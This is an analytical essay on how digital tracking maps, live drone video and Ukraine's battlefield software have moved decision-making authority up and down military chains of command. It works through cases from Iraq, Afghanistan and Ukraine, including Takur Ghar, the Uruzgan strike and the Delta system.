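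The consultants warn that the scores may not be rigorous enough for tests of statistical significance, though they add that each interviewee was an expert with first-hand experience. That experience is a fair reason to believe the interviewees' accounts, but it doesn't make 29 people a representative sample. The consultants could not arrange interviews with the Black Watch, one of the better-equipped British battalions. They also left out friendly fire, because public data were unreliable and some investigations were still open. Someone was most likely to have had to answer for a decision in those incidents, so the study can't show whether accountability changed with Blue Force Tracking.

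They put the scores on a scale from zero to one and drew them as charts without printing the values, so only the direction of each difference is clear:

- Tracking beat earlier practice on how current and how precise the information was, and was slightly better on consistency.
- It did worse on the number of sources people drew on and on how much they trusted the information.
- American interviewees rated the quality of information from the terminals above that from radio, and British interviewees rated it below.
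- Both groups gave the terminals lower marks than radio for reach and usefulness, and about the same marks for delay and reliability.

The low marks are partly due to the questions. Several required people to compare the terminals with radio, but the relevant comparison was between using both and using radio alone. The consultants conceded this to their reviewers. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a unit was worse off for having a terminal.

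The questionnaire covers planning, confidence, radio traffic and whether the system contributed to decisions, but not whether superiors stepped in more often or whether juniors held back because they were being watched. The 29 interviewees would have had difficulty answering such questions anyway because, judging by their listed posts, only three had commanded a company or squadron and none had led a platoon. The interviewers also began by telling each person that they hoped to quantify improvements in combat effectiveness, which was unlikely to prompt complaints about brigade commanders.

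### Reporting and initiative in Iraq

The clearest British example of initiative came about two days into the war, when a company commander in the Royal Regiment of Fusiliers had to get some 20 armored vehicles across a crowded supply road to reach the starting point for an attack. The commander found a gap in the traffic on the terminal's map and timed the crossing for it. The company took its objective 12 hours before the rest of the battlegroup took theirs. Without the terminal, the commander would probably have sent a request to cross to a headquarters that was trying to sort out many such movements at once.

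The standard American example is Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates on the way to Baghdad. Tisserand's *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* (2006), an Army War College study, presents it as a case of self-synchronization. The Office of Force Transformation appears to describe the same action. One brigade was to secure the bridge, and a second was to pass through about four hours later. The two were out of radio contact, but the map showed that parts of the second brigade were as much as 18 hours behind. The commander at the bridge switched from holding the crossing open to a hasty defense, in time to defeat a major counterattack.

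This evidence also calls for caution because the US-UK study is inconsistent, describing the assault as turning into a defense in one place and the brigade as delaying its attack in another. The officer who used the map so well showed initiative, which fits the theory, but led a battalion-sized task force, two levels below the division's general and one level above the captains. Tisserand's study drew on a survey of 539 officers, far more than 29, but its hypothesis concerned combat effectiveness, and the study had the same sponsor.

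Self-synchronization also requires neighboring units to use the system. The 7th Armoured Brigade and the US Marines had agreed to use it to coordinate a handover of positions, but once fighting started, they ignored it and sent liaison officers instead. Another Marine unit, which had a single terminal, gave up on it.

The same network let headquarters direct units from farther away. The commander of an American cavalry squadron operated 40 to 200 kilometers ahead of division headquarters, instead of the usual 10 to 20, and the division could still send him new orders by text. Before the satellite equipment arrived, the division's headquarters could communicate only when stationary and generally within 10 kilometers of one another. The network therefore did not necessarily reduce the squadron's freedom, since the general might well have kept the cavalry closer without it.

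The commander of the division's 1st Brigade said that a glance at the map let a senior officer switch from planning the next operation to following the current one, and that this became easier with practice. The consultants list this under flexibility, because commanders could give direction wherever it was most needed, but nobody asked the battalion and company commanders whether they found the extra direction helpful. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this easier switching also weakens the protection that juniors get from having an overloaded superior.

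### Complaints from the 4th Infantry Division

Two years earlier, Dudley, Johnston and colleagues (2001) had asked company commanders something closer to that question in the 4th Infantry Division, which was the first to receive FBCB2 and now tries out the Army's newest command software. For *Making the Transition from Analog to Digital Warfighting*, a study for the Army Research Institute, they interviewed the commander of the division's 1st Brigade, two battalion commanders, four company commanders, four platoon leaders, and various staff officers and operators. The interviews were about training, especially a large exercise in the fall of 2000. The sample was too small for statistical analysis. Most of the researchers worked for TRW, a contractor that had written manuals for these systems, which makes the criticisms they recorded more believable.

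The leaders were enthusiastic about the system's effect on reporting. Several said the map eliminated one of their most time-consuming tasks in combat, which was finding out by radio where their subordinates were. One battalion commander no longer had to ask whether a company had started to move, and thought this gave both levels more time to think. One company commander, able to see a lead platoon's position on the map, gave it more freedom and began sending it 1,000 meters ahead, as doctrine recommends. The company had never done so before because nobody trusted reports of where the platoon was.

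Another company commander, by contrast, said that light infantry platoon leaders already had more autonomy than captains in armored units, and that "with the digital stuff, we have even less autonomy". If a platoon turned the wrong way, the captain would start to correct it, but then the brigade commander would come on the battalion's radio net and demand that somebody straighten out the company. The captain, who reported doing the same to the company's platoon leaders, acknowledged that it might make the unit more effective.

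Here the brigade commander took some authority from both levels below, leaving the captain no chance to fix the problem and the battalion commander no part in supervising the captain. A model with only two levels of command cannot represent this. The habit of taking over from subordinates then spread downward, because the captain had the same view of the platoons.

Dudley and colleagues suggest that some senior officers who appear to be micromanaging may be looking for information, and that the senior officer sometimes has the better view. Hill and Niemi make the same argument for flexive command, and it will sometimes be right. It doesn't fit this story, because the captain had already seen the mistake and was correcting it.

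Captains spent less time reporting their positions, but they had to spend more time making sure their vehicles appeared on the map. The map was useful only if vehicles kept transmitting, so one battalion commander refused to let units start an exercise until 95 percent of their terminals were on the air. The unit with the best record went home first and the one with the worst went home last, and crews that stayed above 95 percent for long enough received medals. Staff could check compliance vehicle by vehicle. In a sample from one day, 88 of 102 available terminals were working. Company commanders also said that going digital had doubled their workload, partly because they didn't yet trust the system and kept paper maps as well.

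Formal authority changed in one area, requests for artillery fire. The crew of any vehicle with a terminal could now send one, but friendly fire had been a problem in exercises, so some battalion commanders allowed only company commanders and their fire-support teams to do so. Other units required clearance at each step of the chain of command, which used up part of the time the software had saved.

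Junior commanders did gain time to prepare, because digital orders reached every level almost at once and companies could start getting ready while the staffs above them were still planning. In one illustration the researchers based on real exercises, companies learned of a 6 a.m. attack before midnight, instead of at about 3 a.m. under the older method. Those three extra hours are a substantial gain under mission command, which leaves juniors to work out how to carry out an order. The researchers also worried that company and platoon leaders might feel less ownership of a plan if software gathered the facts for it without their involvement.

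### Relief and supervision

A later RAND study, *Networked forces in stability operations* (2007), compares three units that served in northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005. Two were Stryker brigades, built around wheeled armored vehicles, with the Army's full set of digital systems. The third, the 101st Airborne Division, had only limited digital communications. The comparison might have offered a stronger test of whether networks changed who made decisions, but it was designed to find out whether they gave units better information and made them more effective.

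On the available evidence, tracking freed junior commanders from some reporting but also exposed them to closer supervision. The two effects are hard to separate, because a captain who no longer has to send a position report also can't delay it or explain the position before superiors see it. The relief from reporting is better documented, with evidence from both exercises and war. The evidence of closer supervision comes from a few officers in one brigade, all talking about training.

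Senior commanders probably interfered less during the invasion. A brigade commander at a training center has one brigade to watch and faces no real enemy, while the 3rd Infantry Division was moving fast across a very large area. Urgency and overload should both have protected captains' authority, as they do for subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model. The symbols on the screen could also be five minutes old, which made them a poor basis for directing a firefight, unlike the live drone video that generals later used.

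The map's level of detail probably mattered as well. The 4th Infantry Division had terminals in individual tanks and infantry vehicles, so a brigade commander could see the shape of a company's formation and notice one platoon going astray. In the 3rd Infantry Division, a company was often a single symbol, so higher commanders could not see its platoons on the map. Most of the British and American officers in the US-UK study thought terminals should go no lower than company level, because below that they would distract the crews. That limit would also have kept platoons off the brigade commander's screen.

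## Live drone video and the dispute over micromanagement

A symbol on a tracking map told a general roughly where a company was. Live video from a Predator drone showed individual people and what they were doing at that moment. Such video was scarce at first. According to Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, a single drone system supported the US Army's V Corps when it entered Iraq in 2003, but about 700 drones supported it a few years later. (Ukrainian command posts have since come to depend on similar feeds.)

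A Predator's pilot, camera operator and intelligence specialist usually sat at a base in the United States. Satellites carried the drone's video to analysts elsewhere and to headquarters around the world. The video came with no recommendation, so whoever watched it had to work out what it meant.

### What a drone camera leaves out

A camera has to zoom in to show people clearly, which narrows the area it covers. Singer quotes a warning from Major Louis Bello, who coordinated artillery and air support for the 10th Mountain Division in Afghanistan in 2002. Bello said that video tends to "seduce" commanders into neglecting whatever is off the screen, although much of the time "what's happening elsewhere is more important."

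The picture could also be poor. A Predator's night camera recorded heat instead of reflected light, and the video lost more detail when it was sent by satellite (Milani 2003, *Pitfalls of Technology*). Milani, the Army officer who compiled the inquiry report on the battle of Takur Ghar, compares the video from that battle to 20/200 vision, roughly the threshold for legal blindness in the United States.

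Viewers filled the gaps with what they expected to see. During the same operation, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because the plan had American troops there.

### Two generals at the screen

General Tommy Franks ran the war in Afghanistan from Tampa, Florida. *From Fog to Friction* (Snodgrass, 2012) retells a scene from Franks's memoir in which he spent hours watching Predator video of insurgents in a sport-utility vehicle, then personally arranged for two F/A-18 jets to attack it with 500-pound bombs. Franks commanded all American forces in the region and had the formal authority to do this. Snodgrass, a Navy officer, objects that it took hours Franks could have spent running the campaign.

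According to one critic cited in the trade publication *Inside the Pentagon*, Franks stayed far from the war partly because the Defense Department wanted few troops in Afghanistan, which discouraged him from moving a large headquarters there.

Singer opens with an unnamed four-star general who spent two hours watching a compound. Two insurgent leaders went in, and other men came and went, openly carrying weapons. The general concluded that the compound was a legitimate target and that any civilians inside must have known what it was for. He ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. He told Singer the story proudly, as an example of taking personal charge of operations he would have to answer for.

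Two hours of video is good evidence about armed men in a courtyard but much weaker evidence about people who stayed indoors, and it can't show what they knew.

Singer calls such an officer a "tactical general". The phrase reverses "strategic corporal", which the Australian Army's reprint of *Tactical Generals* credits to General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps in 1999. Krulak's term described a junior Marine whose decisions on the spot could affect a whole war, and who therefore needed the training and authority to make them. In Singer's example, a 20-year-old corporal could now call in air strikes that a 40-year-old colonel once directed, but the same communications also let a general choose which bomb to use.

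### Takur Ghar

The battle of Takur Ghar in March 2002 is an unusually well-documented case of video moving control up the chain of command. It was part of Operation Anaconda, an attack on al-Qaeda and Taliban forces in the Shah-i-Kot valley. Early on March 4, a helicopter tried to land a Navy SEAL reconnaissance team on top of Takur Ghar, a 10,000-foot mountain. Neither satellite-type imagery nor the sensors on an American gunship had found the al-Qaeda fighters dug in there. The fighters hit the helicopter, a SEAL named Roberts fell out, and the damaged aircraft came down seven kilometers away.

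The lieutenant colonel in charge of the reconnaissance teams was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain. He had no video, but he had radio contact with the main units involved, and he quickly made a plan. A gunship would fire on parts of the mountain to give Roberts a chance to escape, and the rest of the team would fly back for him.

His superior commanded the special operations task force, whose staff was on an island off Oman, more than 1,000 miles away. The staff had access to Predator video, and early in the fight the task force commander ordered the lieutenant colonel to hand control to the staff. Milani writes that the video was the main reason for the order, and that without the video the lieutenant colonel would almost certainly have stayed in charge.

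The staff now had to run the rescue over crowded, unreliable satellite radio. They sensibly decided that a rescue force of Army Rangers should land away from the spot where the enemy had already hit two helicopters. The instruction either never reached the Rangers' helicopters or got lost in repeated relays, and the lead helicopter flew to that same spot. The enemy shot it down while the staff watched on video. Five of the seven Americans who died in the battle had been aboard.

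Milani argues that the lieutenant colonel would have insisted on a different landing site and could have given the order over a more reliable short-range radio. At a review that May, the task force commander conceded that leaving the lieutenant colonel in control would probably have been better.

The lieutenant colonel was missing information too. Nobody had told him that the SEALs had changed their landing site, and his plan stalled because the gunship's crew would not fire without knowing whether other Americans were near Roberts. Leaving him in charge might not have saved Roberts, but it could well have saved people on the Rangers' helicopter. The staff in Oman made the right decision about where to land but failed to communicate it, and video of the mountain could not show them how badly their messages were getting through.

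People who watched the same video also disagreed about what it showed. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the conventional ground forces, thought he had seen three men capture and execute Roberts. Others saw Roberts attack a bunker, and an officer from his unit told that story at the memorial service. Forensic evidence later showed that Roberts was already dead when the drone filmed the scene, and the man on the screen was an enemy fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's pack.

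In 2003 Milani could not establish who had been shooting at that fighter. In a 2015 addendum, he concluded that it was probably John Chapman, an Air Force sergeant whom the SEALs had left behind because they believed he was dead. Even with a continuous recording, autopsies and physical evidence from the mountain, investigators took 13 years to reach a probable explanation of about 15 minutes of video that a commander watching live would see only once.

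### The Uruzgan strike

In February 2010, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, a ground commander kept the authority to decide but could not see the vehicles he was deciding about. His US Special Forces team, a type of unit normally led by a captain, had landed near the village of Khod with Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for more than three hours and described them to an air controller who was with the ground commander.

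The crew was looking for weapons, men of fighting age and signs of an attack, all of which helped justify a strike under the rules of engagement. When the vehicles turned away from the village, the people tracking them described the movement as flanking. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported two children. The pilot passed this on as two "possible" children, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. After further discussion, the children were described as "adolescents", and the controller said that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

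The ground commander approved the strike, and helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were then 11 to 21 kilometers from his team, depending on the account. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians and wounded 12. The passengers were unarmed members of the Hazara minority, traveling together at night for protection from the Taliban.

Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, uses transcripts of the drone crew's conversations to argue that everyone worked to meet the conditions for a lawful strike without seriously asking whether the passengers might be civilians. Holder wrote for Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons, and acknowledges that one case can't show how common this was. But the transcripts support the point about this strike, and they also suggest that the decision to fire surprised the crew, who had shaped it for hours,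 apparently without regarding it as theirs.

The ground commander kept formal authority throughout, but much of the real authority had shifted laterally to people in Nevada. Although they had no right to order the strike, they chose how to describe the situation to him.

The inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). It also blamed two command posts above the ground commander for failing to analyze the information and warn him that the vehicles were not a threat. The posts then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths, although the rules required them to do so immediately. McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for waiting several hours, but said others had wasted that time.

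General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition commander, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Two junior officers received a milder admonishment that stayed in their local files. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew separately. A reprimand is an administrative measure, but it usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times. The inquiry found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

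Those given the heavier penalties therefore included commanders whose headquarters had contributed too little. If a brigade staff had examined the video closely and called the ground commander to ask about the children, some junior officers would have considered it interference, but it might have prevented the strike.

### The case against micromanagement

Singer collected many complaints about senior officers who called subordinates during operations. One battalion commander in Iraq had four generals telling him where to put his units during a battle. A brigadier general watching Predator video in Baghdad radioed a special operations captain four levels of command below him to say where individual soldiers should stand. During Operation Anaconda, Hagenbeck's staff took calls from officers as far away as Tampa and the Pentagon, some of whom only wanted details for their own generals' morning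 briefings.

In *Nanomanagement*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with American and British officers who had served in Iraq, Sowers (2011) coined the term "grifting", or cheating the hierarchy, for controlling people below one's immediate subordinates. The Baghdad call fits that description.

Singer argues that micromanagement does practical harm as well as hurting feelings. A general who does a captain's job leaves undone work that the captain can't do. Seeking approval also takes time. One Air Force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives had sat in somebody's email queue for six hours. A former Predator squadron commander worried that lieutenants who learn to rely on people at distant screens will one day be generals with little practice in making decisions.

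Singer also gives the general's side. Nobody knows a commander's intent better than the commander, and subordinates have lost battles by misunderstanding it.

In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that micromanagement was a threat to survival in combat. Russia or China could jam the links that close supervision depends on, so junior leaders would have to fight without it. Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* reports his example of an officer who is ordered to destroy the enemy on Hill 101, finds the enemy on Hill 102, and should take Hill 102 without calling back for permission. Milley called this disciplined disobedience, in which a subordinate breaks a specific order to achieve its purpose.

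Colonel Mark Boone made a similar case in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021). He wrote that colonels were making decisions that belonged to captains, and that power to approve lethal strikes had moved to higher headquarters. He wanted battalions, companies and sometimes squads to hold that power in a future war.

None of this shows how often senior officers interfere. Singer's interviewees are mostly anonymous, Boone gives no figures, and people have little reason to mention a general who watches the video and says nothing. But the complaints come from several services and from both senior and junior officers, so they probably describe a real habit.

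### Lamb's defense of oversight

Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, argues that the danger of micromanagement is greatly exaggerated. He is mainly concerned with civilian leaders. Reviewing American military operations since the Second World War, he finds that too little oversight did far more harm than too much. He says people have misremembered some cases of too little oversight, including the intervention in Somalia, as meddling.

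He extends the argument to generals, saying that fear of micromanaging seems to have made them reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigade commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. He cites the Army's own study of brigades in Iraq, which concluded that methods that plainly worked did not spread across the battlefield. Some brigades, free to choose their own methods, presumably kept using worse ones, and their soldiers and Iraqi civilians suffered as a result.

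Lamb accepts that American doctrine should lean toward decentralized decisions. He thinks leaders should overrule a subordinate only when their wider view shows that the larger enterprise is at risk. He considers it harmful micromanagement when leaders overrule someone because of their own past experience or some other bias.

By that standard, the four-star general had a reasonable claim to approve the strike on the compound, since civilian deaths there could have damaged the whole campaign. But his wider view gave him no advantage in choosing the size of the bomb. Franks's pursuit of one vehicle is harder to defend, at least as Snodgrass tells it, because it required no knowledge that only a regional commander would have.

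The Uruzgan strike supports Lamb's argument. The command posts were supposed to have the wider view and the time to question the drone crew's reports, and McHale faulted them for not doing so.

Takur Ghar exposes a problem with Lamb's rule. The task force commander took control because the video convinced him that his staff saw more than the man on the spot, so he would have believed he was following the rule. A general can't easily tell whether he has a wider view or just a sharp picture of one small area. Hill and Niemi's flexive command has the same problem.

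Lamb and Singer also disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Singer objects to generals who direct individual fights, while Lamb's best military example concerns methods that senior commanders could have imposed on every brigade over months. A general could do what Lamb wants without watching live video. The hard cases are strikes like the one in Uruzgan, in which a single decision in a small fight can affect the whole war.

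### Technology, civilian casualties and careers

Interference has more than one cause, though both sides tend to treat it as one problem with a single cause. Snodgrass quotes the writer Bing West, a retired Marine: "risk aversion leads to intervention, and information technology enables it." Risk aversion has at least two sources, fear of killing civilians and fear for one's career.

Takur Ghar is the best evidence that technology alone has an effect, because civilian casualties play no part in Milani's account of the decision and the commander seems to have wanted only to run the rescue well. But a video feed doesn't force commanders to interfere. A faculty member at the Army War College told Breaking Defense about four-star generals who watched a platoon on Predator video and asked for its radio frequency, and about another commander who set limits and left subordinates to work out the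 rest. The faculty member attributed the difference to personality. Technology also helps subordinates pass decisions up. Defense One's *The Army Wants to Let Troops off the 'Digital Leash'* points out that they can now ask headquarters for guidance at any time and for any reason.

Fear of civilian casualties moves strike approvals up the chain of command largely through written rules. The United Nations attributed 596 civilian casualties to NATO and Afghan government forces in 2009, 61 percent of them from airstrikes, and McChrystal had tightened the rules to reduce such harm. Boone blames counterinsurgency as well as technology for moving approvals from captains to colonels. When orders reserve a strike decision for a colonel, a captain needs the colonel's approval whether or not there is drone video.

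Despite that fear, some decisions stayed with junior commanders. In Uruzgan, eight months after McChrystal's changes, the ground commander could still approve a strike because the rules classed it as self-defense against an expected attack.

Career incentives explain why a commander might watch closely even when the rules leave a decision to someone else. The four-star general said that he would answer for a bad strike. General Wesley Clark gave much the same reason for bypassing two subordinate commanders and matching weapons to targets himself during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. Other brigade commanders probably drew a similar lesson from the reprimands after Uruzgan, whatever McChrystal intended.

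Milley wanted subordinates to take risks, but he also said, "If they fail, you fire them." He allowed for mistakes in less important matters, but not for losing a battle. Officers can't always know beforehand which kind of mistake they might make, so they have a reason to ask permission and share the blame with a superior.

The causes need different remedies. Snodgrass proposes that networks should by default show senior officers only the detail appropriate to their level, with more available on request. The Pentagon did something similar during the Kosovo war, when it switched off Predator feeds in all its offices except the watch floor because they had become such a distraction. Limiting the detail would reduce casual interference, but restoring a captain's right to approve a strike requires a change in the rules of engagement. Neither measure helps an officer who expects one wrong guess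 to end his or her career. Even if enemy jamming cut off contact with the generals watching, that officer might still wait for the link to come back before acting.

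## Ukraine's battlefield software

Ukrainian officers at every level watch live drone video and work from shared digital maps, even though both armies constantly jam radio links. General Milley warned that Russian jamming could cut the links that close supervision depends on. In Ukraine, these links let a company get fire support without sending a request up the chain of command. They have also let the commander-in-chief call a company commander and direct the fight himself.

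### Kropyva, GIS Arta and Delta

Volunteers began two of Ukraine's main battlefield programs. One of them, Kropyva, comes from Army SOS, a charity that first supplied food to soldiers and civilians in the Donbas, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian news site. Kropyva puts a digital map on a tablet and calculates how to aim a gun. It first became popular among artillery units.

GIS Arta matches targets with artillery. The user selects a target on a touchscreen, and the program highlights the batteries within range. It also accounts for which ammunition suits the target, so it might assign a mortar team to fire on soldiers in the open and a howitzer battery to fire on a vehicle. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, a fire mission can follow a sighting within 30 to 45 seconds.

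A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka created Delta because information from early drones reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone. Yaroslav Honchar, one of the group's founders, told the New York Times that the army largely resisted the program for years and clung to paper maps (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*). The Ministry of Defense took Delta over in 2023. Janes reported that in August 2025 the defense minister ordered its use at all levels and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange", although Kropyva, another program, was still popular.

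Soldiers open Delta on phones and tablets, and generals open it at headquarters. Each level of command has its own permissions. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, an analysis from a Washington research institute in about late 2024, describes its main tools:

- A map, to which users add more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Each entry names its source, so a battery can contact the person who reported a target.
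- A shared schedule, in which drone crews plan about 106,000 flights a month.
- Live video from drones and ground cameras. The owner of a stream chooses who may watch it, though a company can hardly shut out a general.

### From sighting to shot

The British researcher Jack Watling observed Ukrainian forces periodically over three years. His paper *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations* (2025) compares the older way of calling for artillery with the one most Ukrainian batteries now use.

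On the older route, a company commander decides the company needs artillery and requests it. The officer who controls the guns weighs the request against the ammunition left, other calls for fire and the risk of revealing the battery's position. If that officer agrees, a fire controller with the forward troops calls in the shots and warns nearby soldiers. The messages pass through battalion headquarters and sometimes brigade headquarters.

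Most Ukrainian batteries have replaced the fire controller with a drone team. Nearly all drone crews upload their video to a shared system, which anyone with the right credentials can open. In Watling's example, staff at a brigade command post notice a target on another unit's video and tell the battery to open the same feed and fire. The gunners correct their aim by watching where the shells land.

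| Step | Older route | Route through shared video |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | Forward troops report to the company commander | A drone crew streams video that several headquarters can open |
| Request | The company commander must ask for fire | The company may mark the target on the map, but need not |
| Approval | The officer who controls the guns, often after messages through battalion and brigade | The brigade command post, which directs the battery |
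| Aiming | A fire controller with the forward troops | The battery, from the video |
| From report to first rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |

The chief of staff of one battalion in the Khartiia Corps gave the times to Méheut and Konovalova, so other units may be slower. A battery that finds a target with its own drone may not need anyone else's agreement, though practice probably varies.

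The faster route does not by itself give the company more authority. The company commander no longer has to wait for permission, but the brigade can also choose a target in front of the company and have it shelled without hearing from the company. In Watling's example, the brigade chooses the target. Only the people who used to pass requests along clearly lose a role.

Units send out attack drones in a similar way. In a bunker of the First Separate Assault Regiment, Méheut and Konovalova watched a duty officer log the coordinates of a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A marker appeared on the map for all nearby units to see, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. When the first one missed, the duty officer sent the location and video to drone teams from two other units. The reporters mention no request to a higher headquarters.

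### What the AI does

As of 2026, AI in Delta mainly finds things in video. A program called Avengers scans thousands of streams at once for enemy equipment, including camouflaged vehicles. In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. On the regiment's screens, frames are green around Russian equipment, red around Russian soldiers, blue around Ukrainian forces and orange around doubtful cases. The duty officer still decides whether to log the target and whom to send.

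GIS Arta recommends guns, but matching range and ammunition to a target can be done without AI, using only a map and fixed rules. AI recommendations are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the head of the ministry's AI center showed Méheut and Konovalova SPECTR, a chatbot that draws on Delta and other programs. Commanders were soon to try it when planning attacks. Two months earlier, the ministry's AI chief had predicted that the advantage would go to a system that "proposes solutions" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

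The ministry's developers already have some authority because they choose the footage that trains the detection models, and a busy duty officer is less likely to notice a vehicle that the software hasn't framed. The developers will have more authority if commanders start choosing among attack plans that SPECTR has drafted.

### Authority in small units

The best evidence of decentralization comes from a company command post that Watling visited in February 2024. Six people there could follow the battle in real time and strike targets with the company's own weapons, using very little radio traffic. A month later he visited one in a highly capable Western army. That post had comparable information, but it had a much larger staff and had to talk to its platoons almost constantly.

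Watling attributes the difference to links between neighboring units. The Ukrainian company could open the video of the units on either side, so its decisions fitted theirs without coordination by a higher headquarters. British companies in Iraq in 2003 had no such link by radio. Units in Ukraine now fire across one another's boundaries so often that Watling calls it the main way of engaging an enemy advance.

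This fits the theory that giving tools to junior commanders decentralizes authority, since the company gained both information and the means to act on it. But Watling adds that Ukrainian units have achieved this to varying degrees, and the units that let foreign researchers and reporters into their command posts are probably among the better ones.

### The commander-in-chief on the line

A Ukrainian battalion typically keeps six drones in the air, four of which watch the front line to track its own troops as well as the enemy. Senior headquarters can therefore see a unit's mistakes in detail that was once available only to staff at instrumented training ranges. Even good units make many mistakes on such ranges, because their leaders act on partial knowledge. Instructors wait until after the exercise to discuss these mistakes, but a general watching a real assault is strongly tempted to correct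 them immediately.

General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief until July 2026, intervened in junior commanders' decisions fairly often. According to Watling, he contacted battalion and company commanders directly on sectors he considered important, took their reports and directed their actions. *One Army, Two Generals* cites a senior army source who told the news site Ukrainska Pravda that Syrskyi wanted to control everything down to "the exact location of a trench". Other sources said he issued coordinates for infantry positions.

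Watling describes the damage at each level when a general calls a company directly. Junior units begin to wait for the next instruction, and attacks lose momentum. The commanders in between stop understanding what the general wants, become passive, and struggle to regain control when his attention moves elsewhere. His own headquarters assigns staff to follow small fights instead of planning the larger campaign. Battalion and brigade commanders may lose the most authority.

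Watling suggests understandable motives for this behavior. Most generals have more experience of small fights than of running a campaign, and under pressure they return to what they know. They also want to save soldiers whom they can see heading into trouble. Watling says the behavior is not uniquely Ukrainian, and the earlier American dispute was about much the same thing.

Watling argues that a general should sometimes call a junior commander directly. He imagines a company that breaks through and keeps advancing after Russian artillery has disrupted the jammers that protect it from drones. The battalion can't easily tell where that protection now ends, but a higher headquarters with a survey of radio signals often can, and its warning could prevent heavy casualties. In other cases, he thinks headquarters should use the weapons they command to make up for a subordinate's errors and leave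 the subordinate in charge.

The picture also leaves out things a commander on the ground would know. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Roger McDermott points out that a blue icon can't show whether a company's leader has slept in the past two days, or whether two of its platoons have just lost their most experienced sergeants.

President Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi and Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister, in July 2026 after a dispute between them. Fedorov had accused Syrskyi of meddling in field commanders' decisions and replacing officers who disagreed with him. Meduza's *Why Ukraine's military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (2026) calls micromanagement "the central charge" against Syrskyi. He replied that he fought around the clock while his critics were good only at presentations.

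The charge is credible even though Fedorov was a rival and most of the other critics are anonymous, because Watling, who had no part in the quarrel, described the same habit a year earlier. The dismissal is weaker evidence of accountability, because strategy, forced mobilization and personal dislike all contributed to it, and no particular order to a company prompted it. Delta would allow a more specific inquiry, since it keeps all its data and records who reported each object.

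### Points for confirmed strikes

E-points, a reward scheme that gives military personnel bonuses for confirmed strikes, influences drone crews without anyone calling them. Fedorov introduced it as minister of digital transformation, before he moved to the defense ministry. His plan for winning the war called for 50,000 Russian soldiers a month to be killed or wounded too badly to return. The scheme supported that goal by rewarding crews for attacking Russian soldiers.

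Officers at the front told Meduza that the scheme affects what crews attack. They said the incentive to kill Russian troops conflicts with other missions, above all supporting Ukrainian units on the ground. A brigade commander may need a drone crew to watch over an infantry position through a quiet night, when the crew can earn more by looking for targets elsewhere.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bonus changes which project the subordinate likes best. The crew is still free to choose and the brigade commander still has the right to give orders, but whoever sets the value of each target influences thousands of choices in advance. Because E-points measures performance, the ministry needs to supervise crews less, but brigade commanders may have to supervise them more, since crews now have a reason to prefer work other than what their commander wants.

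The front-line officers' complaints do not show how many missions the scheme diverted. Commanders also disagree about the cause of the problem. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reported a public argument in which the commander Ryan O'Leary said that Ukraine had fixated on enemy infantry and was losing control of the area behind the front. Robert Brovdi, who commanded the drone forces, blamed a lack of resources. Both may be right, since where crews send their drones matters more when drones are scarce.

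### Jamming

Jamming has decentralized control of the radio spectrum. Ukrainian companies have their own jammers and adjust them as Russian drones change frequency, but those jammers also block Ukrainian drones. Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, a battalion's drone crews had two hours to hit a list of targets. The operation took eight hours because, although their own battalion had cleared frequencies for them, neighboring units were still jamming and nobody could easily tell which ones.

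Watling finds that having a higher headquarters decide who may jam what and when doesn't work, because the frequencies change too quickly and too many units are involved. Requests swamp the higher headquarters, and the lower ones can't act while they wait. Companies do better when they agree on jamming directly with their neighbors. The enemy creates the kind of overload that protects subordinates' authority in Aghion and Tirole's model.

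Jamming has done much less to stop generals from watching the front. Some part of the spectrum is always open, and Starlink satellite internet carries video and data back. Delta's servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian strikes. Users told CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that Delta and Kropyva can work offline, so a company that loses its connection still has a map.

ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a 2026 interview with the military analyst Rob Lee, describes an increasingly serious Russian effort to jam Starlink. If the effort succeeded, the general would lose sight of the company, but the company would also lose the view of neighboring units that lets it act without a headquarters.

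### Exposed headquarters

Radio traffic can also get a commander killed. Jan Kallberg argued in a 2023 article for CEPA that micromanagement had become "punishable by death" because constant transmissions let an enemy find and destroy a command post. He cited a social media tally of 6 Russian generals, 72 colonels and 176 lieutenant colonels killed by then, and said most had died in strikes on their command posts. Some Russian regiments were on their third or fourth set of leaders.

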